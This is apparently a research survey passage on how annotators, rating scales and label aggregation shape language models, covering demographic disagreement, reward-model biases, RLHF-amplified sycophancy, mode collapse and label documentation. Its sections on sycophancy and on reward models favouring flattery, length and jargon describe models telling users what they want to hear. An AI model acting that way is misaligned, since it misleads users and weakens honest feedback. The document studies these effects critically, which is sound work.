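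The participants' reasons are better evidence. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted a response with pragmatic advice. Two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because it gave them realistic options. A losing response can therefore be a sensible answer, but a few chosen examples can't show how often that happens. A single response may also be enough to preserve both views. The paper's opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed, and one good answer could give both dates.

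Kraus and Kroll, by contrast, argue that disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines is noise, and that the team should fix its cause. They would preserve disagreement when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Evidence that annotators often contradict themselves supports their caution, because a soft label of 60% can reflect either what three people prefer or a mistake by one person.

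Coyne argues that the rule for combining labels should depend on the annotators' role. If they extend the designers' judgment, he thinks a single verdict is often appropriate. A single verdict is also defensible for factual questions, because if 11 people are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 75% of the time. For community standards, he prefers the share of votes, which preserves the division of opinion. If annotators have authority, the rule has to be fair. Majority rule is the usual default, and he finds it easier to justify when people vote on many issues and the losers on one can win on another. A developer may also need to weight the votes of majority and minority groups when annotators represent a community or hold authority, but he thinks this is probably unnecessary when they only extend the designers' judgment.

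## How the choice of annotators and rating methods changes a model

Groups of people can rate the same responses differently without much effect on a model trained on their ratings. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested for such an effect directly by varying whose ratings a model learned from, the number of points on the rating scale, the method for combining several people's ratings, and the training method.

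The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person read five responses and rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that each was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped or helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, or 5,475 for each criterion.

Every prompt was about gender, and some were hostile. In one, a user asks why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". All the responses came from one small model without safety filtering. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy, so the responses probably varied more than an ordinary chatbot's would.

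They then trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, mostly with DPO, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score the new responses. It scored toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. The results below are averages across the seven models.

### Training on different groups' ratings

According to the abstract, men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. This figure compares odds. If half of women would call a response toxic, their odds are 1 to 1 and men's are 0.82 to 1, so about 45% of men would call it toxic. The odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher for Black participants than for White participants, and 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals. If 50% of White participants would give the higher rating, about 59% of Black participants would. If 50% of liberals would, about 56% of conservatives would.

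Seven of the 70 comparisons between groups were significant at about the 1% level, where chance alone would produce about one. The groups therefore probably differ, though only on some criteria. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any criterion.

In the first training experiment, Ali and colleagues compared pairs of groups by training a separate model on an equal number of ratings from each. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware responses 4.9 percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings did so 4.6 points more often than those trained on Black participants'.

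The last two results reverse the order in the survey, where conservative and Black participants gave the higher ratings for emotional awareness. People who rate most responses as emotionally aware may distinguish less between them, which would leave the model less to learn from. These results do not mean that these groups care less about emotional awareness.

These are differences between trained models, which most research on annotator demographics doesn't measure. But when two human experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 responses, they agreed with them only 85% of the time on average. Random scoring errors mostly cancel out over many responses. A more serious problem is that the researchers measured toxicity only by GPT-4o-mini's standard, even though the participants disagreed about what is toxic. No participants rated the trained models, so nobody knows whether women would prefer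 the model trained on women's ratings.

Chance may also have contributed to the differences. Each participant rated five responses drawn at random, so the groups rated partly different responses. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. In each comparison, all seven models learned from the same two sets of ratings, so their agreement does not rule out an effect of which responses each group happened to rate. Training on the ratings of two randomly chosen groups of the same size would show how large a difference arises by chance.

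### Scales, merging and training methods

The next two experiments concerned toxicity alone. The table shows how far each version of the data reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Ratings used for training | Labels available | Reduction in toxicity (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating, five points | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Every rating, reduced to three points | 5,475 | 0.225 |
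| Every rating except neutral ones, reduced to two points | Fewer than 5,475 | 0.198 |
| Average for each response | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote for each response | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One person's rating for each response | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | About 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, a difference of 0.084 on the scale. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among annotators is informative and that preserving it makes models safer.

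The set with every rating was about three times as large as the set of majority votes, and the researchers did not train on a random third of it for comparison. Size cannot fully explain the full set's advantage, because the averaged set was no larger than the majority set and did almost as well as the full one. Preserving disagreement cannot fully explain it either, since averaging erases disagreement just as voting does.

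A more likely explanation is that majority voting works badly with about three people per response and five possible ratings. Suppose three people rate response X at 2, 4 and 5 for toxicity, and three others rate response Y at 1, 2 and 4. Neither response has a majority rating, and the researchers broke ties at random. Random tie-breaking would correctly rank X as more toxic only two times in three, while the rounded averages (4 and 2) would always do so. This would also explain why majority voting did barely better than using one person's rating. A developer with ten annotators and a yes-or-no question might see a much smaller gap.

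The five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than the two-point scale, a difference of 0.044. However, every participant had used the five-point scale, and the researchers created the two-point version afterwards by merging categories and dropping all the neutral ratings. The experiment therefore shows the harm from discarding detail that a developer has already collected, not how people would have answered if they had seen only two options.

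The fourth experiment compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model write several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. GRPO reduced toxicity by 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. But GRPO's reward formula converts a human rating into a number, and the paper does not explain how new, unrated responses got a reward. The gap may therefore come from the set-up rather than a general weakness of GRPO.

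DPO training on emotional awareness alone reduced toxicity by about 0.146, nearly as much as training on majority votes about toxicity. The models may mostly have learned a general difference between decent and nasty responses, which both kinds of ratings reflect. All seven also had plenty of room to improve because their safety training had been weakened or removed. Two of them did no better than guessing on a general-knowledge test. The choice of annotators and rating methods could matter much less, or in other ways, for a commercial chatbot that seldom insults anyone.

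### Larger studies of how people judge chatbots

Other projects have covered many more countries and topics. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), people wrote their own prompts and rated responses from 21 models. DICES-350 contains safety judgments of conversations between people and chatbots. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and separately hired annotators in those countries to build the Community Alignment training dataset.

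| Project | People | What they judged | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 from 75 countries | Responses to their own prompts | 68,371 ratings |
| DICES-350 | 104 | Whether conversations were safe | 36,050 ratings |
| Five-country survey | 15,000 | Four responses to each of 20 prompts | About 300,000 choices |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Four responses at a time | 233,319 comparisons |

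The designs suit different questions. Almost everyone in DICES-350 rated all 350 conversations, so researchers can compare groups on identical material. In PRISM, each prompt has a single annotator, so if older people give lower ratings, they may have stricter standards or they may ask questions that chatbots answer badly. Community Alignment has at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts.

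The survey offers the best evidence about whole populations, because the polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Participants chose among a default response from Meta's Llama model and three that the researchers prepared. For most prompts, two of the prepared responses expressed opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning, and the third was balanced. People's choices varied widely within every country. When the researchers gave 21 language models the same prompts in English, the answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, a position that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

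None of this shows how a model would change if its annotators changed. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. The researchers trained one version of a Llama model on all of PRISM's ratings pooled together and another that also learned each person's own tastes. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned and talked to these two versions, to the original Llama model, and to a fourth version that received a written description of the participant. They didn't know which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the original model and the personalized version 5.8 points above it.

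Pooling the preferences of a varied group therefore produced most of the benefit, although longer responses explain much of the pooled version's advantage. The experiment did not include a model trained on an equal number of ratings from a narrow group, such as young American men, and such a model might have done just as well.

### How much demographics explain about one person

Average differences between groups are a poor guide to how any one member will rate. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reports how 262 people rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Black annotators' ratings averaged about 0.29 points higher than White annotators', and people aged 60 to 64 gave ratings averaging 0.31 points higher than the youngest group's. Women's and men's ratings hardly differed.

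Even these gaps may reflect individuals more than groups. Each person rated about 50 comments, and the original analysis did not account for one strict person producing 50 strict ratings. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the data with a separate baseline for each annotator. They found no clear effect of any demographic trait by itself, either here or in a hate speech dataset with 1,385 annotators. Their method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so modest group differences could still exist. The regression by Ali and colleagues did include a baseline for each participant, which makes the differences in their survey more credible.

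Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model on about 147,000 ratings from five datasets, including DICES-350, to predict how a particular person would rate a text. Adding the person's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people whose other ratings were in the training data, but an arbitrary identification number improved them much more. Demographics added almost nothing for people who were not in the training data. The improvement from demographics came mainly from annotators whose combination of traits was unique, because the model could use that combination to identify them.

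*When the Majority is Wrong* provides some contrary evidence. Demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings by 10%, and adding survey answers raised the improvement to 22%. If the test included people whose ratings were also in the training data, part of that gain could have the same explanation.

Demographics seem to matter more for particular content. Maurer and colleagues found signs that women rate comments with slurs about prostitution as more toxic than men do. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. But such patterns are not very stable. When the researchers split the 4,309 annotators of another dataset into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

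### What a representative pool can and cannot do

If groups differ mostly on particular items, merging labels can hide a group's view on those items. Suppose a group makes up 13% of a large annotator pool, and 80% of its members find a joke demeaning, compared with 40% of everyone else. Overall, 45% find it demeaning, so a majority vote of the pool labels it harmless. Prabhakaran and colleagues called in 2021 for datasets to include each annotator's labels, as Xu and colleagues note. With those labels and a record of each annotator's group, a developer could at least find such items.

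When few annotators label each response, a smaller group often has no vote on it. If three people drawn at random label each response, 66% of responses will have no annotator from a group that makes up 13% of the pool. The group will have the two votes needed for a majority on fewer than 5% of responses. This happens even if the pool matches the census perfectly. None of these studies tested how much this lack of votes harms the group once a model is trained. Ali and colleagues compared merged with unmerged ratings, but measured only overall toxicity.

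A representative pool gives a fair estimate of the whole population's views but can give a poor estimate of a small group's views. PRISM's representative US sample had 300 people, so it would include about 39 members of a group that makes up 13% of the population, and the margin of error on a percentage for that group would be about 16 points. Xu and colleagues suggest recruiting by quota and weighting the results afterwards. A developer can recruit extra members of a small group and then weight their answers down when estimating the overall average. Maurer and colleagues also suggest sending particular items to the people those items concern, for instance by having many women of different backgrounds label slurs against women.

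Even perfectly chosen annotators cannot express a preference for a response they never see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this with PRISM's prompts, replacing the annotators with a model judge that always chose the response closest to one set of values, such as traditional ones. Models fine-tuned on the judge's choices among PRISM's original responses hardly moved towards those values because the responses were too alike, although they came from 21 different models.

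The researchers then asked a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values". At least one response was traditional in 60% of these sets, compared with an average of 15% under ordinary sampling. Models fine-tuned on the judge's choices among these responses beat their original versions in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons on the chosen values. The gains would probably be smaller with a real group of annotators, because they would choose less consistently and because the same judge also scored the results.

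## Habits that models learn from annotators' preferences

A model can become long-winded or flattering even if its annotators hardly care about length or flattery. If most of them slightly prefer longer or more flattering answers, the reward model learns that preference and the training that follows amplifies it.

### How a small lean grows

Suppose annotators compare pairs of equally good responses, one 100 words longer than the other, and choose the longer one 55% of the time. Two annotators would then agree on 50.5% of the pairs, so an agreement check would show almost no sign of the preference for length. To match the 55%, the reward model has to score the longer response about 0.2 higher (ln(0.55/0.45)).

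If the reinforcement learning that follows worked perfectly, each response's new probability would be proportional to

old probability × exp(reward / β)

where the old probability is the supervised fine-tuned model's and β is the strength of the drift penalty. Say the fine-tuned model writes the longer version half of the time. With β at 0.1, the extra 0.2 multiplies the odds of the longer version by exp(2), or about 7.4, and the trained model writes it 88% of the time. With β at 0.05, it does so 98% of the time. The model would keep to the annotators' 55% only if β were 1. If the reward model adds another 0.2 for every further 100 words, very long responses gain even more, although the annotators may never have read one.

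*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that RLHF makes a behaviour more common exactly when responses that show it have a higher average value of exp(reward/β) than responses that don't. To trace a habit to annotators, researchers therefore need to find a bias in the labels, a matching bias in the reward model and a change in the trained model's behaviour, but few studies cover all three.

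### Finding leans nobody was looking for

Most research on these habits starts with a suspicion, such as a preference for long answers, and tests it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that needs no list of suspects:

1. An OpenAI model turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's gives a numerical record of how the two differ.
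2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. This restriction encourages each feature to capture one recognisable difference.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values for a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop features whose descriptions don't fit. About 20 of the 32 survive on average.
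4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

Because the first three steps don't use the annotators' choices, a developer can find out how its responses differ before paying anyone to compare them. Responses in PRISM, for example, differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question, while those in Community Alignment differed more in topics and values.

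Movva and colleagues applied the method to those two datasets and five others: HH-RLHF (Anthropic's 2022 comparisons), PKU-SafeRLHF, LMArena, a Reddit dataset and Tulu 3. LMArena collects votes from users of a public website who compare two models' responses. The Reddit dataset uses upvotes on people's comments, and Tulu 3 is a mixture of preference data for training an open model. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers.

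| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
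| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

Some preferences conflicted between datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other feature compared across the datasets. Developers often mix such datasets, so the conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unintended ways.

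These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues do not claim that the features caused the choices. For example, Community Alignment's annotators tended to reject responses that mentioned sustainability, even though about 75% of them describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that they rejected these responses because sustainability was irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to penalise the subject where it is relevant.

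The features capture much of what drives people's choices. Predictions based on them scored 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same data. Some Community Alignment annotators also wrote down their reasons. These reasons matched at least one of the pair's active features 60% of the time, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

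The votes against refusals on LMArena are the most worrying result. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request, and voters overwhelmingly chose the other, which often complied. The researchers swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small reward model on the corrected data. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to score the best response above the others, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other skills.

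The 37% safety gain reported in the abstract is an increase of 37 percentage points in how often a reward model picks the safe response. The researchers did not train a chatbot to see whether it became safer. The corrected reward model did better than the 25% expected from random scoring, but it was still wrong more often than right.

Relabelling also overrides the voters' choices. This is reasonable for a developer with its own safety policy, but the corrected data no longer record what users preferred. The same correction moved 16 of 30 models in LMArena's ranking by at least 50 rating points.

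### Length, lists and jargon

Singhal and colleagues reported in 2024 that longer responses tended to win in preference datasets. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote a response to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote it again to remove the exaggeration. The two versions differed mainly in that feature. Three people, four reward models and three general-purpose language models judged each pair.

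The reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs. In their training data, when only one response had such formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The gap probably comes from differences between the two sets of pairs rather than from training strengthening the preference, because people who judged the rewritten pairs chose the structured version about as often as the models did. In ordinary data, a response with a list differs from the alternative in many ways besides formatting.

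The evidence is stronger for jargon. Annotators had chosen the response with more jargon only 54.4% of the time in the training data. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models favoured jargon far more than people did, and differed from the human majority on over half of the pairs. For length, the models scored the padded version higher 60.1% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a language model, so their results cover only the reward model. In PRISM-X, which did train models, length explained much of the gain from pooled ratings. Length can also be a sign of quality, since a thorough answer usually takes more words.

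To correct this, the researchers gave the reward models extra comparisons. They took pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, added it to the losing response, and kept the original winner. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by about four or five points for lists and flattery, which the reward models had not originally favoured more than people did. A developer should therefore measure whether a reward model favours a feature more than people do before trying to correct it.

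Another approach is to give length its own term in the reward model, much as Movva and colleagues did in their regression, and leave that term out when training the language model. This may also remove the reward for useful detail. Where people differ in taste, personalization may work better. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48 points, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

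### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues report that Sharma and colleagues found annotators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models also favor agreeing with the user. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

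They then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, agreement with the user became more common on the prompts where the reward model favoured it and less common on the others. Selecting responses by reward makes this almost inevitable. It is more informative that a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the supervised fine-tuned model it came from.

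Strong optimization can make a behavior more common even when that behavior scores lower on average. Suppose a model can correct the user in one way and agree in ten equally likely ways. Annotators prefer each of nine agreeing responses to the correction 60% of the time, but they prefer the correction to the tenth, which is grovelling, 99% of the time. The nine each score about 0.4 above the correction and the tenth scores 4.6 below it, so agreement scores slightly lower on average. If the model starts out agreeing half of the time, training with a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.1 would still raise this to 98%, because the model can drop the grovelling response and keep the other nine.

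Annotators may favour responses that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that if shared mistakes matter, the problem should be worse when the person who writes the prompt also judges the responses. PRISM and Anthropic's 2022 project both worked this way. A developer could test the conjecture cheaply by having a second annotator judge the responses to some prompts. The problem may also come from sources other than hired annotators. OpenAI has attributed a lapse in one model's behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

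Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief, with the amount just large enough to stop agreement from rising. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test it. Papadatos and Freedman had found in 2024 that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among several responses. The penalty depends on a reliable detector of agreement, and a model under strong optimization may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

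Shapira and colleagues also think their results support replacing human feedback with explicit rules or supervision by models. The experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues is a reason for caution about supervision by models, because general-purpose models acting as judges chose the flattering version 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

### A confident tone

The evidence on confidence comes mainly from labels. In HH-RLHF, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question did worse, and direct advice beat clarifying questions by 7 points. On Reddit, definitive answers gained 8 points. PRISM's participants showed the opposite preference on contentious subjects, where responses that asserted a firm opinion lost 8 points.

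The HH-RLHF feature combines doubt with evasion, so annotators may have been rejecting unhelpful answers rather than honest doubt. A reward model may not distinguish between the two. Hosking and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both studied overconfidence in 2024. According to Movva and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues found that training on HH-RLHF increased it. To prevent this, a developer could add comparisons in which "I don't know" is the correct answer and is preferred to a confident invention.

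### Familiar phrasing and lost variety

Ask a chatbot for a joke about coffee five times and it may tell the same one five times. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of it to annotators' liking for familiar text. They model the reward as a response's real quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, the model before any fine-tuning. Among equally good responses, perfect training would then make each one's new probability proportional to

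(old probability)^(1 + α/β)

If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so a joke that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely.

The researchers estimated α using HelpSteer, a dataset whose annotators rated correctness separately from overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings, annotators tended to rate the more probable response as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These values can't be used directly in the formula, because the researchers averaged the log-probability over the tokens in each response, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. Clear, well-organised writing may be both more probable and more helpful, so some of the preference for more probable responses may reflect good judgment.

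Trained models lose variety. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a measurement in which the number of plausible next steps in a text fell from about 12 in base models to about 1.2 in aligned ones. Annotators' preference for familiar text is only one possible cause. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the loss to the drift penalty used in preference training, which it says gives majority opinions too much weight. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data.

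The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* requires no training. Instead of asking for one joke, for example, the user asks for five with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, by one measure, as ordinary requests did. But much of the gain may come from asking for several answers. People rated the variety of the jokes, on a scale from 1 to 4, at 1.83 with ordinary requests, 2.93 when the model listed several jokes, and 3.01 when it added probabilities. Adding probabilities helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all possible answers.

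Developers can also change the training data. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that keeps good but rare responses, and another that adds a reward for novelty and surprise.

### Overused words

Chatbots became known for words such as "delve" and "intricate". To look for the cause, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had each version write the rest. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the version with instruction and preference training used it 51.4 times. For "underscore", the rate rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

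This shows that the final model changed but does not show that the annotators' comparisons caused it, because the second version had also learned from demonstrations and safety training. Juzek and Ward therefore ran an experiment with 400 people from countries in the Global South, where many annotators live. Participants compared 30 pairs of abstracts. The two abstracts in each pair were similar in length and content, but one contained more of the overused words. After the researchers removed careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of them favoured the abstract with more of these words.

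This lean is statistically significant in a simple test, but that test treats every rating as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. The researchers also ran a regression that accounts for these repeated ratings, but they tested whether the share differed from zero rather than from one half, which is the relevant comparison. In the published figures, the share is only about 1.5 standard errors above one half, so chance remains a plausible explanation. Participants also slightly disliked the abstracts that contained "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most.

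There is even less evidence about sentence patterns. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the overuse of "not X but Y" constructions and concludes that human feedback is probably the decisive source. It describes this as an inference because it did not compare models before and after preference training. Some commentators have suggested that "delve" is more common in the English of African annotators, but follow-up research has not confirmed this.

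### Demonstrations that go beyond the model's knowledge

An annotator may write an accurate demonstration full of facts that the model never properly learned in pre-training. Training the model to imitate that demonstration might teach it to state details confidently, whether or not it has learned them.

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues tested how fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts affects a model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They asked a base model simple questions, such as the capital of a country, under many different prompts. They kept the facts it always got right and those it never did, then fine-tuned it on 8,000 of each. Its accuracy on other facts it had already known peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unfamiliar ones. When they trained only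 on familiar facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

So the unfamiliar facts caused the harm, but the model was losing knowledge it already had rather than inventing answers to questions it could never answer. Interference between similar facts seems to be the cause. Training on invented places with realistic names made the model forget real places, while training on up to a million facts about random codes caused almost no forgetting. If the model had simply learned to make up answers, training on the codes should have caused similar harm.

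Two remedies worked. One penalises the model for changing its answers too much during fine-tuning. This cut the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts. The other updates only the model's attention layers, which move information between parts of the text. The model then learned the task but almost none of the new facts. Both remedies also reduced forgetting on Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions and answers.

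Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the invention of facts more directly, using 3,468 prompts with answers written by volunteers and other crowd contributors. They split each answer into separate claims and removed those the base model did not seem to know. One method, from earlier research, used the model's confidence in each claim. In their own method, they asked the model five questions about each claim, twice each, and kept the claim if at least two questions got a matching answer and no more than two got a contradictory one. They then fine-tuned a model on each version and asked it for biographies of 500 people.

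| Training answers | True claims | Unsupported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,061 | About 9,000 | 4 |
| Filtered by confidence | 5,043 | About 6,100 | 3 |
| Filtered by questions | 2,561 | About 2,000 | 252 |

The second filter reduced invented claims the most, but it also halved the number of true claims, mainly because the model now refused half of the requests. Some of the rewritten training answers were refusals, so the model learned to refuse partly by imitating them. The confidence filter provides clearer evidence about unfamiliar facts, because unsupported claims fell by about a third while true claims and refusals hardly changed.

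Guidelines alone can't solve this problem, because annotators don't know which facts a particular model has learned. The developer has to check their answers against its base model, and repeat the check for each new base model.

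## What records to keep and how to trace a behaviour to its labels

In 2026, OpenAI traced a rise in ChatGPT's mentions of "goblin" to a reward signal that was meant to pick out good answers but also favoured metaphors about creatures. Mentions had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other settings. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company retired the personality, removed the signal and filtered the training data for creature words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often.

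When rewards come from annotators' comparisons, a developer has to trace a model's habit past the rewards to the annotators who preferred responses with that habit and the instructions they followed.

### Existing documentation schemes

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed that every language dataset come with a "data statement" describing the texts and people behind it, so that readers could judge whether a system would work for a different population. For annotators and the people who wrote their guidelines, the statement covers age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. A revised version in *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021) adds the number of annotators, links to the guidelines, agreement scores, known errors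 and details of pay.

Data statements describe the people who produced a text separately from those who labelled it. The annotator writes the text in a demonstration, while a model usually writes the responses in a comparison. For entirely synthetic datasets, Bender and colleagues suggest describing the people whose writing trained the generator, which for a chatbot would mean the people who wrote much of the web. Recording which version of which model wrote each response would be far more useful.

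*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics. Its questions cover who collected the data, how much they were paid, whether the people in the data consented, whether anyone could identify them, and whether the creators kept the raw data. However, Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets for tracking provenance or versions, so even a complete one may not show which labels followed which guidelines.

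*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to what a developer needs. It asks for the exact instructions, the perspectives the team sought or screened out, the platform, the pay and any analysis of disagreement. It also asks how the team turned individual answers into final labels and whether annotators can later withdraw their data. It does not ask which models wrote the responses or in what order annotators saw them. The answers also describe the project as a whole, but someone investigating a model's bad behaviour has to sort individual labels.

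Published papers often omit basic details about annotation. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract information about 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. The papers explained recruitment for 90.4% of the tasks, but released guidelines for only 34.1% and described annotators' training for 18.7%. The researchers searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned annotation, so the rates across the whole field may be lower. They found no evidence that an author checklist introduced in 2022 brought a substantial immediate improvement in reporting. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) describes a similar gap in public dataset repositories, which document a dataset's uses most fully and its collection and processing least.

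### Project, annotator and label

A developer needs records about the project, each annotator and each label. The project record should include the purpose of the labels and the annotators' role (extension, evidence or authority), which determines whether an unusual answer counts as a mistake. It should also cover how annotators were recruited, how and how much they were paid, how their answers were combined, and any batches that were discarded. Finally, it should include the full text of every version of the guidelines, the reason for each change and the date each vendor began using each version.

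Each annotator's record starts with a pseudonymous identifier, a code that replaces the person's name. The vendor keeps the list linking codes to names separately. Under the code, the developer stores the annotator's vendor, languages, qualifications, training and test results, with the guideline version each test covered. The code must stay the same across batches so that the developer can gather one person's labels. Even then, the code identifies an account, which its owner may have rented to someone else.

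The label record covers one judgment or dispute. Here is an invented example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Comparison 20418, batch B-31 |
| Guidelines | Version 4.0, in use at vendor B since 18 May |
| Prompt | How long does a sprained ankle usually take to heal? |
| Left response | Gives a typical range and lists warning signs; written by model M7 |
| Right response | Declines to answer and suggests seeing a doctor; written by model M6 |
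| First answer | Annotator B-117: right slightly better; 19 May, 10:42, after 38 seconds |
| First reason | "No medical advice allowed" |
| Second answer | Annotator B-052: left much better; 19 May, 14:05, after 71 seconds |
| Second reason | "Simple question, sensible answer" |
| Dispute | Opened automatically because the answers differed |
| Final ruling | Right better, under rule 6.2; reviewer B-R3, 20 May |
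| Use in training | One comparison for reward model RM-12 |

A merged file would keep only the prompt, the two responses and the verdict that the right-hand one was better. The other fields help investigators test different explanations for an apparent preference for refusals. For example, if refusals usually appeared on the right, annotators who habitually clicked on the right would seem to prefer them. If M6 wrote most of the refusals and also wrote better prose, annotators may have chosen its responses for their style.

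For a demonstration, the record should contain the annotator's original text, every later edit and its author, and any software used in writing it.

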